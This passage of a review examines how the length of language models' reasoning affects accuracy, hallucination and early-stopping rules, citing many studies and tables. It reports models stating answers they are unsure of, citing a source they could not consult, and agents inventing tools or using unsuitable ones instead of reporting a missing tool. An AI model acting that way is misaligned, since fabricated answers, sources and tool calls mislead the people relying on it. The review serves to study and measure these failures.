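Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answer (24 per cent against 11 per cent). This is good evidence that guessing among listed options doesn't fully explain the result. A random guess would rarely match an AIME answer, which can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, which matters because only chains that end wrong can count as harmful. Even without listed options, a model may also guess among a few plausible numbers.

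Their second reply is that the position of the first right answer hardly changed when they varied the random seed, the words that forced the answer and the model that extracted it. They checked this with one model on one benchmark, using a rank correlation. That measure shows that the same questions tended to need more steps in each setup, but not that the model had solved a question when its first right answer appeared.

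Guan and colleagues' 16 trial answers protect better against luck, because one lucky guess raises $P(k)$ by only a sixteenth. But some luck remains, because $k^*$ is the cut with the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent at each of 20 cuts. With 16 trial answers per cut, the best cut would score about 73 per cent on average, and the chain would appear to lose 23 points even though the model's true accuracy never changed. The problem disappears if the model is always right or always wrong, which may be one reason the loss is so small on MATH and so large on GPQA.

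Guan and colleagues tested how much the number of trial answers matters by using only some of the 16:

| Trial answers per cut | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the peak | 74.7% | 69.1% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy lost, in points | 11.07 | 9.87 | 9.34 | 9.03 |

The loss was still shrinking at 16 trial answers. The four values lie almost exactly on the curve $7.0 + 8.1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of trial answers. If that pattern continued, the loss would level off at about 7 points, so most of it would remain after this correction.

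### What hindsight adds

Even with unlimited trial answers, Guan and colleagues' measure can show a loss when extra reasoning does no harm on average, because some chains go wrong by chance. Suppose that halfway through a chain a model is undecided and would answer correctly half the time. It then reasons on and settles on the right answer in half of its chains and a wrong one in the other half. Accuracy is 50 per cent at both points. But the measure uses the best point in each chain, chosen with hindsight, which is the end when the final answer is right (100 per cent) and the middle when it is wrong (50 per cent). The average peak is therefore 75 per cent, and the measure would show a loss of 25 points.

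Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, set out the comparison that avoids this. At any point in a chain, let $\pi$ be the probability that the trial answer is right, and $\Phi$ the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues. The expected gain from stopping there is

$$\pi - \Phi$$

In the undecided chain, the model at the halfway point has a 50 per cent chance of being right whether it stops or continues, so stopping gains nothing. To measure the difference between stopping and continuing, researchers have to choose a point without looking at how the chain ended, then let the model continue from it several times.

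Zhou, Rong and Lin had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model solve MATH problems and forced a trial answer every 512 tokens. In each chain, they took the first right trial answer within 2,048 tokens as a starting point. This gave 379 starting points, and the model continued four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). From 348 of the starting points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Lucky trial answers can still inflate this loss slightly, because the starting points were chosen for having right answers.

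The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, new continuations kept the correct answer 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent at the other points. The original failures were therefore partly due to chance, but these problems were also much more prone to them. *Settle* (2026) reports a similar concentration. Of 12,013 points with a correct trial answer, 93 per cent were followed only by correct trial answers, and the other 851 came from 121 of 457 chains.

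Some models give up answers they have properly worked out. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) read 80 cases in which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it had counted some twice and changed the answer to 198. But the researchers had added "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early, which encourages this kind of doubt, and the sample includes no cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer.

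### Curves that fall although answers improve

Zhou, Rong and Lin also found a flaw in a common way of plotting accuracy along the chain, which averages only over the chains still running at each length. If three of four chains have the right answer and two of those three finish, the plotted accuracy falls from 75 to 50 per cent although no answer has changed. Chains for easy questions tend to finish early, so the average increasingly reflects hard questions and the curve falls. Long chains look worse than short ones for the same reason when researchers ignore difficulty.

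They separated the two effects by following the same chains from one cut to the next. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy among running chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but finished chains dropping out of the average lowered it by 24.4. In all six models tested, the chains still running kept or improved their accuracy on average. Caldarella and colleagues plot the chance that a chain is still correct after its first right answer, which falls to about 20 per cent after 100 further steps. That curve may be distorted in the same way, since only chains that run for 100 further steps count towards its end.

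### How much of the effect survives

On competition mathematics, the careful estimates of the accuracy gained by stopping earlier roughly agree. An oracle that stopped each chain at its best point raised accuracy by 1.8 points for Zhou, Rong and Lin's smaller model and by 2.5 for their larger one, close to the 1.83 points that Guan and colleagues measured on MATH. The larger model's rate of harmful overthinking fell from 3.4 to 1.1 per cent when the right answer had to appear at two consecutive cuts. On harder olympiad problems, where the smaller model solved fewer than half, the rate was only 3.8 per cent without that condition.

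A real stopping rule would gain less than these oracles, because a trial answer can be briefly wrong even when the model would go on to reach the right one. At 90 points where the smaller model had the right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction, a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong result. Only 32.2 per cent of the trial answers immediately afterwards were right. When the model continued, 93.6 per cent of its final answers were right, compared with 94.4 per cent without the false correction. A rule that stopped the chain just after the inserted sentence would often have returned a wrong answer that the model would have corrected by continuing.

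The larger losses on science and programming questions are harder to judge. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of several random stopping points, on tasks that included both subjects. They found that correctness sometimes fell later in the chain by more than random variation in the answers would explain. This suggests that measurement noise doesn't explain all of the loss, but chains that go wrong by chance could still explain the rest. Zhou, Rong and Lin's method of sampling fresh continuations could separate chance errors from harm caused by further reasoning, but they used it only on mathematics and models of up to 8 billion weights. Until someone repeats the test on GPQA, the 17-point loss that Guan and colleagues found there is better treated as an upper limit on the harm than as an estimate of it.

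## Invented facts and the length of reasoning

Most of the losses in accuracy measured so far are wrong answers to math and science problems, and these errors may come from a false fact or a bad step. Hallucination needs separate tests because it has several causes, and length may not affect them all in the same way.

Suppose someone asks a model what year a small museum opened. If the model never learned the date, reasoning won't supply it, but the model can still either guess or decline to answer. Longer reasoning may make it more likely to decline, or may turn a tentative guess into a confident answer, so invented dates could become rarer or more common.

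If the question comes with a leaflet that gives the date, the model only has to copy it. But as the reasoning chain grows, the model may draw more on its own earlier sentences and less on the leaflet. Of these causes, only this drift away from the source is a direct reason to expect more hallucinations from longer chains. It is also the only one that would be addressed by restricting the answer to words in the leaflet.

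### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

A model can avoid every hallucination by replying "I don't know" to everything. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the rate of abstention, which is the share of questions the model declines to answer. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
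|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, short chains | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10% | 14% | +20 |
| Model A, long chains | 34 | 36 | 30 | 36% | 55% | −2 |
| Model B | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 67% | +50 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With long chains, model A attempts 30 more questions but gets only four more right. Its hallucination rate more than triples, mostly because it guesses more often. Model B can answer far more questions correctly than model A, but it has the highest rate in the sixth column because it guesses on most of the few it can't answer. Researchers use both definitions of the rate, so their figures are not always comparable.

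### Twelve models made to reason for longer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in twelve models answering short factual questions. For seven of the models, they changed the setting for reasoning effort or the token budget. For the other five, they added "Wait" up to twelve times when the model was about to stop reasoning.

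The models were tested on 800 questions from SimpleQA, most of which need a single fact, such as who received a certain award in 2010. Another 824 questions came from FRAMES and require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The models could not search the web, and most of them were instructed to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

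Only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate with more reasoning. Its accuracy on FRAMES rose by 18 points as its average chain grew from 200 to 610 tokens, then levelled off. The early gain came largely from letting the model finish its reasoning, which the smallest budget of 256 tokens had cut off. o4-mini wrote about ten times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

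The hallucination rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly, changed more. On SimpleQA it rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 12 for o3-mini. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 14 billion parameters.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at the two settings. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 per cent of the new hallucinations were on questions that it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a question, it declined to answer in 93.1 per cent of cases and answered correctly in the rest. The changes in both directions thus came mostly from whether the model answered or declined.

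The wording of the prompt could matter even more than the length of the reasoning. With the usual instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80 per cent of the questions, so their hallucination rate could not exceed 20 per cent. The researchers therefore gave these two models different prompts. GPT-5 mini's new prompt did not mention declining, and the model then hallucinated on 40.6 per cent of SimpleQA questions even at low reasoning effort.

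In one of the chains, a guess snowballed as the model invented a source to support it. The question was what year a computer scientist in Toronto became a fellow of AAAI, a society for AI research. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years and said it didn't know. At high effort, it wrongly settled on 2005. It went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure, citing a list of fellows that it had no means of consulting.

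A tight limit on reasoning length reduced hallucinations in Gemini 2.5 Flash because the model often declined to answer when its reasoning was incomplete. But the model also gave many fewer correct answers, so the limit had much the same effect as telling it to answer less often.

### The same models with reasoning switched off

Zhao and colleagues also compared five models with and without reasoning. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without reasoning and the second is with it. The last column is 100 per cent minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

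| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA** | | | |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 28.6 | 29.1 → 59.3 | 58.3 → 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 27.8 | 37.5 → 46.0 | 39.5 → 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |
| **FRAMES** | | | |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 |
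| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 51.0 | 25.1 → 34.7 | 58.0 → 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4 → 54.6 | 42.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 |

On SimpleQA, reasoning changed the number of wrong answers and the number of declined questions in opposite directions for every model. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer wrong answers with reasoning, but no more right ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave twice as many wrong answers and more than twice as many right ones, so the share of its attempts that were right rose from about 30 per cent to about 33 per cent.

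The results on FRAMES are better evidence that reasoning can prevent hallucinations. GPT-5 mini more than doubled its right answers and halved its wrong ones, while declining to answer only slightly more questions. The model may have already learned when Picasso died and when each album came out, and needed the reasoning chain to combine those facts.

GPT-5 mini also shows why comparing reasoning with no reasoning is different from comparing more reasoning with less. On SimpleQA, its rate of wrong answers fell from 82.4 per cent with minimal reasoning to 40.6 per cent at low effort. The rate rose by more than 15 points from low to high effort, but stayed well below the rate with minimal reasoning.

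### Models of late 2026

Figures for newer models are mostly comparisons between models, and they depend heavily on how the hallucination rate is defined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, defines it as the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly. It also reports a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and counts refusals as zero.

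Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has the best accuracy on this test, 68 per cent, with a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gets about 22 per cent of the questions wrong and leaves 10 per cent unanswered or partly answered, so its hallucination rate is about 69 per cent. On the same assumption, Carbon gets about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and leaves about 37 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Carbon has the higher net score because it gives far fewer wrong answers, though it also gives fewer right ones. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, also at its high setting, so high reasoning effort is evidently compatible with few hallucinations.

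Scores barely change between neighbouring effort settings. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, Fable 5.1's accuracy is 67 per cent at "xhigh" and 68 at "max". In an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has a net score of 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh". These gaps are too small to show that more effort helps or harms, and they don't show what would happen at low effort. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model without reasoning, has the lowest hallucination rate in that earlier version, at 1 per cent. This means it declined or only partly answered 99 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, so it is more like the invented model C than a reliable source.

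Developers' own tests show the same trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model firmly stated an answer it was unsure of.

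OpenAI's reported hallucination rates have both risen and fallen. In 2025, Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported rates of 16 per cent for o1, 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini on the company's PersonQA test. These figures helped start the worry that reasoning models invent more facts. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Neither change is evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because the models also differ in training and the rates do not show how many questions each one declined.

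### Inventing a tool

Agents, which can call tools such as a search engine or a calendar program, may show a similar willingness to answer when they should decline. An agent that lacks the right tool should say so. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training models to reason makes them less likely to do so. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one version, the model had no tools and might be asked for the current time in a named village. In the other, it had only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted a hallucination when the model made up a tool or used the unsuitable one.

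In the main experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with the same data and reward. One copy had to write a reasoning chain before acting, and the other acted directly. The researchers then tried two separate remedies on the copy that reasoned. In one, they told it not to use any tool it hadn't been given. In the other, they trained it on pairs of responses in which the preferred response used the tool if it was available and said the tool was missing if it wasn't.

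| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, unsuitable tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, with the instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, with the preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training on school arithmetic, which involves no tools, also raised hallucination, so the model had not merely learned a habit from tool exercises. A general decline in ability can't account for the increase either, because the copy that reasoned still scored 59.8 per cent on a test of following instructions, compared with 62.4 before training.

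Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase in hallucination. Their conference abstract (2026) calls the relationship causal, but the weaker wording is safer because the copy that reasoned also learned the task much better, and in all five rows of the table a higher reward goes with more hallucination. Reasoning may have increased hallucination directly, or any training that makes a model use tools this much more readily and skillfully might have had the same effect. Comparing the two copies at equal reward would help separate these explanations.

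Switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids this problem, and the effect is smaller and uneven. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, reasoning raised its hallucination rate from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent, a difference of four requests out of 296. When it had an unsuitable tool, the rate rose from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose by about four percentage points in both cases. None of these comparisons varied the length of the reasoning chain.

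The table shows a trade-off between reliability and usefulness. The instruction changed almost nothing, while the preference training reduced hallucinations without tools by more than a third and the reward by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues call the loss of usefulness unavoidable, but testing two remedies is not enough to establish that. Every request in their test calls for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The reward is therefore essential as a second measure.

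### Rechecking a false claim

A model that hardens a guess into an answer often does so while rechecking it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, looked for this in chains about the technical specifications of the internet, a subject in which they could verify every claim. They asked 1,515 questions, some with false statements planted in them, and had the model answer each five times. The averages per chain were:

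| | Right answer | Hallucinated answer, sound question | Hallucinated answer, false statements in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 | 1,173 |
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Explicit rechecks | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

Chains that hallucinated on sound questions contained about twice as many rechecks as chains that reached correct answers. This is only partly because they were longer, since they also had more rechecks per 1,000 tokens (6.6, compared with 4.3). Lu and colleagues argue that rechecking reinforces errors because returning to a claim that fits the wording of the question makes the model more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

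The planted errors provide some support for this. The model rejected or corrected almost three quarters of them, but in some chains it identified an error and still invented further facts that agreed with the question.

But the audit varied neither the length of the chains nor the number of rechecks, so hard questions could explain both the rechecking and the errors. The chains were also longer when the model rejected the false statements in a question, averaging 1,254 tokens, than when it accepted them, averaging 1,173. The model rejected them in only 92 questions, but in those cases a stricter length limit might have stopped it before it came to doubt the false statements.

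Lu and colleagues also edited hallucinated chains to correct them, but the correction carried through to the answer in only 22.5 per cent of cases. They had kept only questions on which the model's repeated answers agreed closely, so these hallucinations were probably among the hardest to correct.

### Whether a chain makes an answer look true

A model that finds its own chain convincing should be more likely to give the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how convincing chains are to models acting as judges. Despite its title, the study varied whether the judge could read the chain, not the chain's length.

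Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2 per cent right. Other models, and Qwen3-8B itself, then judged the answers. The table recalculates the results as shares of the wrong and of the right answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without the chain | With the chain | Right answers rejected, without the chain | With the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
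| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The chain made the weak judge more likely to accept answers and the strong judge more likely to reject them. With the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the right ones. Chains written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, made every judge accept more answers, including the strong ones.

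In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4 per cent of its answers just after writing them, although only 36.6 per cent were right. As an outside judge, it accepted 61.7 per cent when it could read the reasoning chain and 53.7 per cent when it couldn't. The chain may therefore make a weak model more likely to accept its own answers. The larger Qwen3-32B instead accepted somewhat fewer answers after reasoning than as a judge without the chain.

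Tu and colleagues also added noise to the chains: four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Placing these sentences at the start of a chain lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6 to 18.4 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4 to 1.0 per cent, although 44.8 per cent of the answers were right. If models react to noise in their own chains as these judges did, irrelevant text would make them abstain more, contrary to the assumption behind the argument for short chains.

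### Losing sight of the image

Drift away from a source is easiest to study with images, because the facts are in the input and the model doesn't have to recall them. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a baseball game with no visible ball. When asked whether the picture contained a ball, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered no, but a reasoning model built from it answered yes because a baseball game involves a ball.

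They first compared eight such reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more across five benchmarks. Because this compares different models, the increase could come from training as much as from reasoning. In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison with 5,000 prompts. Given incomplete or misleading images, slow-thinking models were more likely than fast chat models to invent details that supported a false premise.

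Liu and colleagues then varied the length of the chains within five reasoning models, using three methods. They set a limit on tokens, they added "Wait" to make the model continue, and they steered its internal state. For steering, they averaged the model's internal activations over its long chains and over its short ones, and took the difference at each layer $\ell$:

$$d_\ell = S_\ell^{\text{long}} - S_\ell^{\text{short}}$$

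Adding $\alpha d_\ell$ to the model's activations while it wrote made the reasoning chain longer when $\alpha$ was positive and shorter when $\alpha$ was negative.

Accuracy usually rose with length and then fell. It peaked at longer chains on mathematical problems with diagrams than on questions about what an image contains, where the best length was short or moderate. Removing the content of the chain lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. This is the best evidence in this literature that length itself can increase hallucination, because the researchers changed the length while the information remained available to the model. However, it is evidence that there is a best length, not that the shortest possible chain is best, and all the models came from one family.

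Their explanation is that the model attends less to the image as the chain grows. Reasoning models attended less to the image than the original model did, and less still when steering lengthened their chains, while attention to the instruction's words increased. This fits the baseball example, in which the answer followed from the word "baseball" more than from the picture. But steering alters the activations in every layer, so it may weaken attention to the image directly rather than by lengthening the chain.

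Because reasoning and perception peak at different lengths, Liu and colleagues propose a measure that covers a range of lengths. Let $R_i$ be a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks at one length and $H_i$ its accuracy on perception tasks at the same length, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After sorting the pairs by $R$, the measure is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_i \frac{(R_{i+1}-R_i)(H_{i+1}+H_i)}{2}$$

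Suppose $R$ is 0, 0.5 and 1 at three lengths. If $H$ is 1, 0.8 and 0, the model keeps most of its perception while its reasoning improves, and the area is 0.65. If $H$ is 1, 0.2 and 0, it loses perception early and the area is 0.35. If perception falls at the same rate as reasoning improves, the area is 0.5. The nine models tested scored between 0.46 and 0.63, and the larger ones generally did better. If each model's scores are rescaled separately, a model that loses 2 points of perception could score the same as one that loses 20.

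Invented objects in a reasoning chain often reappear in the answer. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted the objects a model mentioned that were not in the image. The answer contained no invented objects when the chain contained none, and hallucinated answers became more frequent once the chain contained some. This is again a correlation, and a difficult image could cause the errors in both the chain and the answer.

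Kong and colleagues then trained four models to prefer better answers and chains grounded in the image. The share of responses with an invented object fell from 31–37 per cent to 19–24 per cent. With a common training method that treats the chain and the answer as one unit, the share was 27–40 per cent. The new method also used different training examples, so its attention to the chain may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the training targeted how well the chain matched the image, not its length. In the baseball example, the chain was two sentences long, and the invented ball was in the second.

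## Rules that stop a chain early

Ending a chain early is the most drastic decoding constraint and the easiest to build. A program only has to insert the marker that closes the reasoning phase, but choosing when to insert it is hard.

### A fixed token budget

The simplest rule ends the chain after a set number of tokens, whatever its content. *s1* calls this budget forcing. At the limit, the program adds the closing marker and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:". The method can also lengthen a chain by blocking the marker and adding "Wait", which raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 per cent.

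A fixed limit can fall in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, and the limit comes just after it writes 17 × 20 = 340. The model may finish the calculation in its answer if it has room, but it may also answer 340 or guess.

*s1* tests how much accuracy a model can lose when its reasoning is cut short. The researchers trained one version of their model to follow token limits, but it mostly ignored them. Told to reason for up to 1,024 tokens, it wrote 7,939 on average and solved eight of the 30 AIME problems. When the program enforced the limit, the model solved one. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it solved nine whether or not the program enforced the limit. For another version, trained to follow step limits, enforcing a limit of 16 steps lowered accuracy from 33.3 to 23.3 per cent, while the average answer grew from 665 to 1,111 tokens.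 The model seems to have moved some of its reasoning into the answer.

Selecting chains that finish early on their own has the opposite effect, as Hassid and colleagues also found. When *s1* sampled repeatedly until a chain finished within a limit, tight limits gave higher accuracy than loose ones.

Very high token limits do no harm and may help slightly. A limit of about 30,000 tokens ends chains stuck in a loop and lets the model give its best guess. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 1 point on GPQA.

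### Checking during the chain

Early exit replaces the fixed limit with a test that the program repeats as the chain grows:

1. Let the model reason until the next checkpoint, which may come after a set number of tokens, at the end of a sentence or at a transition word.
2. Copy the chain so far, add words that call for an answer, and record the trial answer or the model's confidence in it.
3. Compare the result with a stopping rule.
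4. If the rule is satisfied, close the reasoning phase and let the model answer. Otherwise discard the copy and return to the first step.

The program discards the copy, so a failed check uses computation but does not change the chain. The methods differ mainly in the signal they use to decide when to stop.

### Agreement between trial answers

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built a system called Dynasor that asks for a trial answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens. It measures how many of the last $w$ trial answers match the latest one:

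$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

Here $y_j$ is the trial answer at check $j$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Dynasor stops the chain when $C_k$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. It ignores trial answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm".

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, use a similar rule. They prompt the model for a trial answer at the end of each sentence and stop the chain after a fixed number of identical answers in a row.

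Stopping early is risky because a model can repeat a wrong answer for a while before correcting it. Suppose a model is counting the solutions to a puzzle. It finds five in one group of cases and rechecks them, then finds two more in a second group. Over the chain's eight checks, its trial answers are 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7.

| Identical answers required | Stops at check | Answer | Share of the chain saved |
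|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 (wrong) | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 (wrong) | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 7 (right) | 13% |
| 5 | 8 (the end) | 7 (right) | 0% |

Requiring a fourth identical answer corrects the result but loses most of the saving. This rule would also fail if the model checked the first group once more.

Fu and colleagues offer a proof that stopping on agreement is safe, but it assumes that the probabilities behind successive trial answers eventually settle into a fixed pattern and that the window is long enough to detect this. In the puzzle, the three 5s make the answer look settled when it isn't.

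The published results vary enormously. Fu and colleagues report that Dynasor used 11 to 29 per cent fewer tokens at the same accuracy, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on three sets of competition mathematics. Liu and Wang tested five models. These are their results for QwQ-32B, along with those of a second rule, which they trained to recognise from the model's internal activations when the answer had stopped changing:

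| Benchmark | Accuracy, full chain | Agreement rule | Tokens saved | Trained rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 41.6% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| GSM8K | 96.8% | 89.0% | 54.6% | 96.6% | 44.5% |
| MATH-500 | 98.0% | 59.0% | 77.2% | 93.0% | 31.6% |
| GPQA | 25.3% | 15.2% | 80.9% | 24.2% | 39.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 20.0% | 80.8% | – | – |

The GPQA row means little, because guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. On the other benchmarks, the agreement rule did well only where the model needed little reasoning. Liu and Wang describe the accuracy loss from their methods as small or absent. This is true of the trained rule on most of these tasks, but not of the agreement rule on competition mathematics. In a later comparison in *CALM*, the agreement rule lowered a 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy from 64.6 to 36.1 per cent.

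### Whether better settings would help

To test whether such losses come from a badly chosen setting, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tried 3,520 versions of the agreement rule in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They varied the number of answers in the window, the share that had to match, the interval between checks and the earliest permitted stop. They applied every version to the same stored chains, which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B had generated for three sets of competition mathematics problems.

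Before the test, Mo and colleagues set three standards: saving at least 10 per cent of tokens with a loss of at most 1 point, 20 per cent with at most 2 points, or 30 per cent with at most 3.5 points. No version met any of them. The smallest loss was 2.7 points for a saving of 10 per cent and 11.8 points for a saving of 30 per cent. These averages give a small set such as AIME the same weight as MATH-500. When they weighted every problem equally, the best version narrowly missed the first standard.

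Longer runs had the effect seen in the puzzle:

| Identical answers required | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer that the chain later abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 13% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8% | 7.2% |

In one chain, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten checks in a row before it reached the right one, 46. In another, it kept its first trial answer for 27 checks.

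The rule that required 12 identical answers caused more errors than it prevented. It stopped 216 chains on an answer that would later have changed. Of these, 155 stopped on a wrong answer that the full chain would have corrected, 16 stopped on a right answer that the full chain would have replaced with a wrong one, and 45 would have been wrong either way. The rule lowered accuracy by about seven points across all the chains it stopped. In the earlier notation, $\pi$ was lower than $\Phi$ when the rule stopped them. These counts leave out chains that never finished within their token limit. Counting those as wrong raises the 16 to 57, which is still far below 155.

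The likely reason is that a trial answer isn't always something the model has worked out. Mo and colleagues asked for answers at the same points in a chain using two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16 per cent of the time in the final third. Early in a chain, then, the model often gives a placeholder when asked for an answer, and repeating the same prompt can produce the same placeholder many times.

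With Dynasor's released default setting, which stops after three matching answers, Mo and colleagues saved 77 to 90 per cent of the tokens but lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy. This suggests that users would have to tune the rule for each new model and benchmark. It doesn't refute the savings that Fu and colleagues measured, since a setting can suit one model and one benchmark.

### Confidence in the trial answer

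DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), needs only one trial answer to stop. At each transition word, the program asks for an answer and calculates the model's confidence in it from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the answer's tokens:

$$C = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81, the confidence is about 0.90, so the model would continue if the threshold were 0.95. If the second probability were 0.97, the confidence would be 0.98 and the chain would end. In the puzzle, confidence could help if the model gave 5 a lower probability while the second group of cases was still open.

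DEER met all three of the standards that the agreement rules failed. At one threshold it saved 28.2 per cent of the tokens and lost 0.33 points, and at a stricter one it saved 20.8 per cent with no loss. It also met them on two models that Mo and colleagues had kept aside for a final test. They then combined each signal with each way of placing the checks, to find out which difference mattered. The last two columns give the best change in accuracy, in points, for a given saving:

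| Signal | Where the program checks | At least 10% saved | At least 20% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreement rules' checkpoints | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Agreement | DEER's transitions | −3.8 | −10.2 |
| Confidence | Agreement rules' checkpoints | +0.7 | −3.1 |
| Confidence | DEER's transitions | +0.1 | +0.1 |

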